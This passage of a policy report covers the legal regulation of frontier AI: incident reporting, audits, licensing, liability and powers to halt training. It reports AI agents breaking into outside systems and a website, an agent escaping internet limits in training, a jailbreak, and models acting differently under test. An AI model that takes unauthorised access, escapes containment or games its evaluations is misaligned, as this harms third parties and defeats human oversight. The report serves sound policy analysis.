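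The main official action has been Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The failure to file an incident report is an unlikely basis for a case, given what Snow said. Bonta could instead examine whether OpenAI violated its framework or made misleading statements about it, since both are punishable even without a reportable incident.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted some of these difficulties. It warned that California had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI and from investigators it let in, who agreed to look at only 18 days and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it responded.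 A legal duty to report would have given the state a little information regardless of such terms. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use.

### Near misses and the case for narrow duties

Critics of the two laws think they miss the events regulators could learn most from. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because the same fault often causes both and near misses are far more common. The argument is stronger for loss of control, because the first event to meet the legal definition might be irreversible. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover other cases in 2026 in which agents from Anthropic and Meta entered outside organisations' systems, and one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

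There are good arguments for a narrow definition too. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Models misbehave constantly in small ways, and a small office could miss an important warning among thousands of trivial ones. The Reason Foundation argues that lawmakers should base rules on demonstrated risks, not hypothetical ones. It also fears that the quarterly summaries could become a formality that improves no one's understanding, and that legislators might then turn to heavier rules.

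The concern about volume justifies a filter, but requiring death or injury is a poor one for this risk, because whether anyone was hurt is a weak indication of how close an event came to disaster. Reports could instead be compulsory when a model enters an outside system without permission or defeats the controls meant to contain it. Both events are serious, and rare enough to keep the number of reports manageable. The July attack would have met both tests. The Medicare case would have met the first if the agent lacked permission to open the files. Companies would not have to reveal their weaknesses to competitors or hackers, because incident reports are already exempt from public records laws.

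The Reason Foundation's emphasis on demonstrated risk now also supports a broader definition, because unauthorised access by AI agents was largely hypothetical when Newsom signed SB 53 and has since happened several times. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, similarly calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that will need to give the government enough information about serious incidents and address recursive self-improvement. Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the result, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services itself. The move to that office may help meet the state's need for specialists who can interpret incident reports, which the Institute for Law & AI had warned about.

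New York may be able to act sooner than California. From 1 January its new office can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, without a new bill. The power covers information that would "facilitate safety and transparency", which could plausibly include near misses. A developer might counter in court that legislators had deliberately removed a broader definition of an incident.

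## Independent audits, licences and liability

Under the California and New York laws, most of what officials know about a frontier developer comes from what the developer has written about itself. Audits would have an outsider check those claims, licences would require the company to prove them before going ahead, and liability would make it pay if they turned out to be wrong. As of December 2026, only Illinois has a law requiring frontier developers to undergo audits, and that requirement starts in 2028. Neither the UK nor the US licenses frontier models. Courts in both countries can award damages under general law, but Congress has not passed any of the bills that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

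### The Illinois audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Most of it follows the California and New York laws, and DLA Piper (2026) suggests that the three large states may be creating a national standard by default. The main addition is the audit requirement. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California.

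The developer must choose and hire the auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also mentions rules on access, record-keeping, reporting and publication of the results. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

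This audit checks compliance, so it can't show that a model is safe. If a framework requires a test for hacking ability before each release, the auditor can check whether the company ran it. But a company that set itself lax thresholds could pass every year. The audit would still be useful in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could press a company to clarify an ambiguous passage in its framework before a release depended on it.

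### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require companies to use them. Under SB 813, one of two bills Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an auditor to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors that take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

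The law gives auditors no right of access, so what they can see depends on their contract with the company. Each designated auditor must report to the state each year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but it does not have to hand over its findings about a particular model.

A company might still want an audit in case someone sues it over harm from an AI system. An audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill would have gone further by giving certified companies a defence against some claims. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure the "carrot" and ordinary lawsuits the "stick". The incentive in California's final version is small, which seems sensible while nobody knows how reliable the audits will be.

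The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a 2025 version describes a system for reporting auditors' misconduct. In that version, auditors had to enrol only if they carried out audits that state law required. If the final Act keeps this limit, it will have little effect on frontier models at first, because California does not require audits of them.

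### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators for Anthropic, and Altman then promised them for OpenAI. Unlike an annual auditor, these evaluators could watch a model during training, follow its use inside the company and ask engineers about a problem on the day it appeared. That makes them better suited to the risk of recursive self-improvement, which could arise between two annual audits.

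But the arrangement is voluntary, so the company decides whom to admit, how much to show them and when to end their access. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may also come to share its outlook. In banking, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Embedded evaluators |
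|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, from a list if it wants a designated auditor | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | Usually the developer | No rule |
| What can the auditor see? | Evidence of compliance with the framework rules | Whatever the contract allows | In principle, much of what an employee can see |
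| Who gets the findings? | The Act has reporting and publication rules | No duty to share them with the state | No official has a right to them |

### Are there enough standards and auditors?

Recognised standards are the weakest part of the system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can be certified under it without showing that any particular model will stay under control. At a California hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI disclosure, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. The state's Chamber of Commerce replied that a register of auditors was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, Citizen Portal reports. Financial auditors work from detailed rules that took decades to develop, so the comparison with accounting also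 supports the Chamber's case.

The Chamber's objection is a good reason to write standards quickly, but a weaker reason to have no register. But California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating auditors, and the Illinois duty begins that same day, so some developers may have to hire an auditor before California has designated any. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated in the summer that the field had about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, of which thirteen months remain.

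Independent investigations are also expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The investigators relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Few non-profits could pay such a bill themselves, and an auditor that depends on a company for free credits has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though this does not show that METR's findings were biased. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that a public body controls, would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

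### How a licence works

Medicines are the most familiar example of licensing. A manufacturer tests a drug in the laboratory, gets permission to try it on people and usually runs three phases of trials. It then submits the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration or Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The regulator weighs the benefits against the risks, and the manufacturer cannot legally sell the drug until the regulator approves it.

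The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design, then the factory's production system, and then each aircraft as fit to fly. Under the design target, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Officials could approve an AI model either before training or before release. Approval before release resembles the medicines system, because there is a finished model to test. Approval before training would also cover internal use, but officials would have no model to examine. They would have to judge the company's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models.

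### Licensing proposals since 2023

Altman gave licensing its most prominent early endorsement in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. At the same hearing IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for rules on particular uses of AI instead.

That September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue.

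The framework never became law, and industry support faded. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*). President Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing under its own testing scheme.

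The newest proposals are stricter than the 2023 framework. Amodei's outline would let an agency block models that miss a safety standard. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties.

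A court could also impose something like a licence on one company. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Altman and wants OpenAI barred from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If he wins, a judge will have to decide what counts as approval, and no statute specifies who may give it.

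### The case against licensing

Critics expect licences to cause delay. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new medicines within about six or ten months of accepting an application, while leading AI developers often release new models every few months. A slow regulator could keep useful tools from hospitals or from engineers who fix software flaws. Supporters of licensing want some of that delay. Whether officials would learn anything in that time depends on their staff and their tests.

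A second worry is that licensing would protect large firms, which can afford lawyers and may welcome rules that keep out competitors. Altman's 2023 testimony raised that suspicion. A high threshold would reduce the problem, since start-ups training small models would need no licence. But it would not help a new company trying to compete directly with the leaders, and the threshold might fall over time.

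The most serious objection is the lack of agreed tests. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with those who did not, and an aviation regulator can use aircraft failure rates. There is no equivalent measure for loss of control, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Approving a model on weak evidence might give the public false confidence. Regulators can also come to rely on the companies they oversee. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and 346 people died in two crashes.

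These problems make a full licensing system for every frontier model hard to justify today, but there is still a case for requiring approval in narrower situations. One is the release of an open-weight model, which a later penalty can't undo. Officials could also start with conditions they already know how to check, such as protection against theft of the weights and a working way to shut the model down.

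### Negligence, strict liability and proof

Liability does not require companies to get prior approval, but people who suffer harm can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury that the law recognises. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a congressional event in October saw these rules as a starting point for cases about AI agents.

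Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove that a defect caused the harm, and a court has to accept that software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the decision as part of a trend.

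Proving causation may be harder than proving fault. In May 2026 someone attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages, with hundreds of malicious ones. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI said it was investigating. A court would want stronger evidence than package names, and the developer usually holds the best evidence, the agents' activity logs.

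Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. One trains the model, another builds an agent with it, and a third gives the agent passwords and a task. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* notes that the framework has no legal force. It would help a judge organise the evidence, but it could not replace evidence that companies had not kept.

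Contracts can shift liability from AI providers to their customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright says that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void terms that shift a frontier developer's liability to its customers. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. A company could not defend itself by arguing that its model had "acted on its own".

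### The American liability bills

The main US federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have broken into a computer intentionally. That requirement is a poor fit for cases where a company's AI agent breaks in while trying to finish a task, because there may be no person who wanted the break-in or knew about it.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it treats two groups differently:

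- An **operator** would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A **developer** would be liable, in civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the conduct.

The Hugging Face attack shows how the developer's rule might work in a future case. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skill, so it could hardly have claimed not to know about it. The dispute would have been over whether its isolated test environment and monitoring were reasonable. Without recognised standards, each side would hire experts to say what "reasonable" meant. Good audit standards would make liability work better partly by helping to define it.

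Six days later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This matters because the victims of a runaway agent will often have no contract with the developer to rely on. The draft has no legal effect and would still have to pass both houses of Congress.

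Two older proposals cover a wider range of harms. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products. It would also let claimants rely on circumstantial evidence, which would help when the developer holds the records (Mondaq, *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*). Under Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026, claimants would not have to prove that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable" (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*).

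Opponents worry about punishing developers for behaviour that nobody intended. Participants at the October event warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent broke the law. The Hawley–Murphy bill partly addresses this concern, because developers with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Most Republicans have emphasised competition with China instead, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation.

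### British law

The UK has no general statute on AI liability. A British victim would usually sue in negligence, and British courts are reluctant to award damages for financial loss unless someone is hurt or property is damaged. A firm that spent £1 million investigating a break-in by an AI agent could therefore struggle to recover the money.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it covers only death, injury and damage to private property. It defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether a model used over the internet counts. It also allows a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might use that defence if a model shows an ability that no test had found. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

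British hacking law has a similar gap to the American one, because the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. For one kind of AI, the self-driving car, Parliament has removed the need for victims to prove what went wrong in the software. Under a 2018 law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This works because the harm from a car crash is limited and drivers must already have insurance.

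### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion is considering a precaution that costs $200 million. The table compares two dangers that the precaution would eliminate.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $5 billion | $10 trillion |
| Chance without the precaution | 10% | 0.1% |
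| Expected harm that the precaution prevents | $500 million | $10 billion |
| Most that the company could pay | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected saving for the company | $500 million | $50 million |
| Is the $200 million worth spending, for the company? | Yes | No |

In the second case, the precaution is worth 50 times what it costs to society as a whole, but only a quarter of what it costs to the company. Even if the court ordered the company to pay $10 trillion, the company would lose only $50 billion. Stricter liability rules would not change this. The leading developers have market values far above $50 billion, but those values depend on future sales and would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

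Executives care about more than money, and a catastrophe would endanger them too. Murphy says his bill would make the heads of AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Bankruptcy cannot cancel a prison sentence, but imposing one would still require a working court after the catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance is another option, and the panel in October discussed the Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear plants. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared fund if one has a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, less than 0.2% of the damage in the example. The greater benefit might come before any accident, because an insurer could inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Insurers would need data to set those prices, but no catastrophe of this kind has ever happened.

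The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When carelessness causes a small accident that could have been a huge one, the court would add punitive damages for the danger the company had created. If the same kind of carelessness caused 1,000 small accidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each award would need an extra $10 billion. The company in the example could pay that, so the threat would be real. But a jury would have little basis for choosing 1,000 rather than 100 or 100,000, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Congress would probably have to authorise larger awards, and even then the courts might strike them down.

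## Powers to halt a model or a training run

Governments could stop a dangerous model before it does harm, whereas damages are paid only afterwards, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. As of 4 December 2026, neither the UK nor the US has a law written to let the government stop such a model. The US government can use export controls to cut off a model's foreign users, and British ministers have broad but untested emergency powers. Several bills would create a clearer power, but none has become law. Every known pause in training has been the company's own decision.

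### What the two governments could stop today

The US government came closest to halting a model on 12 June 2026. Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer. They were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

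The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found it and that it supposedly gave Fable users Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026).

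The order worked quickly, but it dealt with possible misuse and who could use the models. Anthropic's American employees could apparently have kept using them, and nothing in the company's account suggests it had to stop training a successor.

The legal basis is also uncertain, because the government did not publish the order. An analysis in Just Security identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under that Act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, as it often does for chips sold to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises more doubt, on the grounds that export rules apply when a company releases technology to a foreigner, and the department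 has said that potential access does not count as release. The order lasted only 18 days, which left little time for a court to settle the question.

Commentators also cite two general American statutes, one of which is the Defense Production Act. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory a president could use it to direct computing capacity away from a training run. But Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase production, and a court might not accept that it lets a president forbid a company from making something. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act only to demand information from developers.

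The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the transaction must involve a foreign interest. The act could therefore cover a foreign company renting American computers to train a model, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training one in its own data centre.

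The UK's broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations without first passing a bill. These can ban activities and confiscate property, so they could in principle close a data centre. The government can use the power only if an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the UK has begun or is about to begin. Ministers must also show that they need the regulations urgently and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

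Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They would struggle to show that a model still in training, which had hurt nobody, was about to cause an emergency. The regulations also apply only within the UK, and most leading developers are American. If an American company lost control of a model in Texas, British ministers could protect British networks but could not order the company to stop.

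Some officials can stop a model for reasons unrelated to loss of control. The UK's Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Neither power would help against a dangerous model whose developer had handled data lawfully.

### Building in a way to stop

A stop order works only if the developer can carry it out. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down before they began training it. This "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer still controlled. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed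 a way to cut off customers training such models.

SB 1047 required developers to state in advance, in writing, when they would shut a model down. If a developer broke the law, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, but the bill gave no official the power to shut a model down directly.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. The possible danger of small models is a good reason to regulate more of them, but a weak reason to leave the largest without a shutdown mechanism. Like the British approach of 2022, the objection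 about risky settings overlooks models still in training, which are not yet used in any setting.

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the idea by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep a working way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the bill would apply to systems built with more than $100 million of computing power by companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million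 a day.

Accounts differ on when the department could act. *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (Asianet Newsable and Varona, 2026) describes a power over systems that officials judge capable of catastrophic harm. Crowell & Moring describe a power that applies when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The difference matters for loss of control because an order issued only after a catastrophe may come too late.

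### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed design is in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

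1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the work presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To extend the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
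4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it with new findings, and must withdraw it once the risk has passed.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

If a company requested a hearing on day 10 and lost on day 40, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order, which could last until day 135. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the halt, so one official could stop a company's work for 45 days. A company that disobeyed could be liable for up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

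An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not use either to avoid the halt. This is the part of the bill that deals most directly with recursive self-improvement.

The evidence the Secretary would need is less clear. The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's law. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, a risk that exists today would qualify even if the disaster were years away, though a court might give more weight to the word "imminent". The Secretary could also issue a provisional order without any technical assessment.

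A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise on these orders, but the Secretary could overrule that advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, lists the office's other duties, which include writing regulations, licensing auditors and reviewing incident reports, with much of this due within 180 days. With that workload, the office might struggle to assess an unfamiliar model over a weekend.

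### A judge's order, or a ban

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies. In mid-October, Reuters and Politico reported on a federal bill under which a halt would require a judge's order.

A judge is harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet member, and would have to hear evidence before stopping the company rather than weeks afterwards. But few judges could assess the evidence themselves. American courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so going to a judge need not cause a long delay. Officials would need to have their evidence ready, though, and they might have very little if the model had only been used inside the company.

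Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban would apply even if no one had noticed a dangerous event. The bill would also pause AI trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, until a federal review system was working. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

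The difficult part of the ban is defining superintelligence. A summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" as well as those able to dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Models already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. The ban might therefore cover existing models if meeting one criterion is enough, but if a model has to meet several, companies could design models to fall just short.

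In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it, but the government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support. A parliamentary committee has separately proposed a single AI regulator, which could in principle hold a narrower power to stop a model.

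### A worked example: the model that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a large American developer is training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its staff discover that the model has repeatedly used outside computers without permission, though nobody has been hurt. The company adds some monitoring and continues training.

Today, officials might never find out. Unless its clause on deception applied, California's law would probably not require a report, because nobody was injured. A member of the safety staff could warn the state attorney general and would have some protection from dismissal. AISI and CAISI would probably know only if the company told them.

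If officials did find out, their options would depend on which law was in force.

| Law or bill | Who could order a stop | What would justify it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law today | The Commerce Department, for foreign users and staff only | A national security reason | Within hours |
| UK law today, if the training were in the UK | Ministers | An emergency that threatens serious damage | Possibly within a day |
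| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, at the attorney general's request | A breach of the Act | As fast as the court acts |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | The same day, if the danger is too urgent for notice |
| October 2026 bill | A judge | Evidence that satisfies the judge | As fast as the court acts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Catastrophic harm, or perhaps the ability to cause it | After consulting two other officials |
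| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No order needed during the pause | Training above 10^25 operations | Before training starts |
| Sobel's bill, if the training were in the UK | No order needed | Proof that the model is superintelligent | From the day it became law |

The FRONTIER Act would do most to inform officials. It lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident and, unlike the California law, does not require that anyone be hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, takes this to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, the company would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had lost control. The very largest developers would also have a licensed auditor reviewing their internal work, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying an imminent catastrophic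 risk.

The Secretary might be unable to halt a model after an incident report, because a stop order requires a much greater danger than a report does. Unauthorised access to a few computers falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The argument for an order would be stronger if the model was also skilled at hacking, since a large cyberattack without human oversight could cause that much damage. The company's lawyers might also argue that a model halfway through training had not yet used 10^26 operations and so was not a frontier model. Congress could close the gap between the two thresholds by letting officials order a short halt, perhaps a week, whenever a developer reports a loss of control, and requiring proof of catastrophic risk only for a longer one.

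Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to report the behaviour to the attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. But the bill's ban on using unreasonably risky models did not cover training, so the attorney general would have needed to find another breach, such as the company failing to follow its own safety plan.

### The halts that companies have chosen

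Companies have stopped work several times in 2026, mostly after something went wrong:

- **August:** OpenAI said that it had paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, until 28 August.
- **August:** Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.
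- **September:** OpenAI stopped most work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **November:** Anthropic announced on the 30th that it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

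These pauses show that a company can stop an expensive project without going out of business, which was less obvious when the pause letter appeared in 2023. OpenAI's September case resembles the worked example, except that the company stopped. But in each case the company decided what to halt, for how long and when it was safe to resume. OpenAI said it would restart only once it was confident in its new safeguards, and it did not need an official's approval. Anthropic's six-week pause was three times as long as the 14-day wait it plans to try between models, but shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

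Governments can also get companies to restrict a model by asking. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and the company complied. Gold reports that OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure. Even when a company complies, a request is a poor substitute for a law, because the government needs no evidence to make it and the company has nothing to appeal against.

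### Planning for an emergency

An order to stop is only one part of an emergency response. Officials would need to know where the model was running, whom to call at the cloud companies hosting it, and whether copies existed elsewhere. They would have to preserve its activity logs before anyone wiped the machines. They would also need a plan for customers who depended on the model, since an abrupt shutdown could disrupt a hospital or a bank. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such disruption in advance.

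The plans both countries have made public deal mainly with cyberattacks. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump's June order provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, run in voluntary cooperation with the industry, and binding directives on defending federal computers. These measures would help if a runaway model attacked government systems, but they do not settle who could shut the model down at its source.

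British ministers manage major emergencies through COBR, a committee that brings together departments, police and intelligence agencies. The UK's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, a lasting pressure on the country rather than a sudden event such as a flood. That now looks out of date for loss of control, which could develop in hours. The new National Agentic Security Unit may help with investigations. Burnham has said that people must be able to step in if AI goes wrong. That would require a named official, a legal power and regular exercises with the companies.

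### Abuse, rivals and open weights

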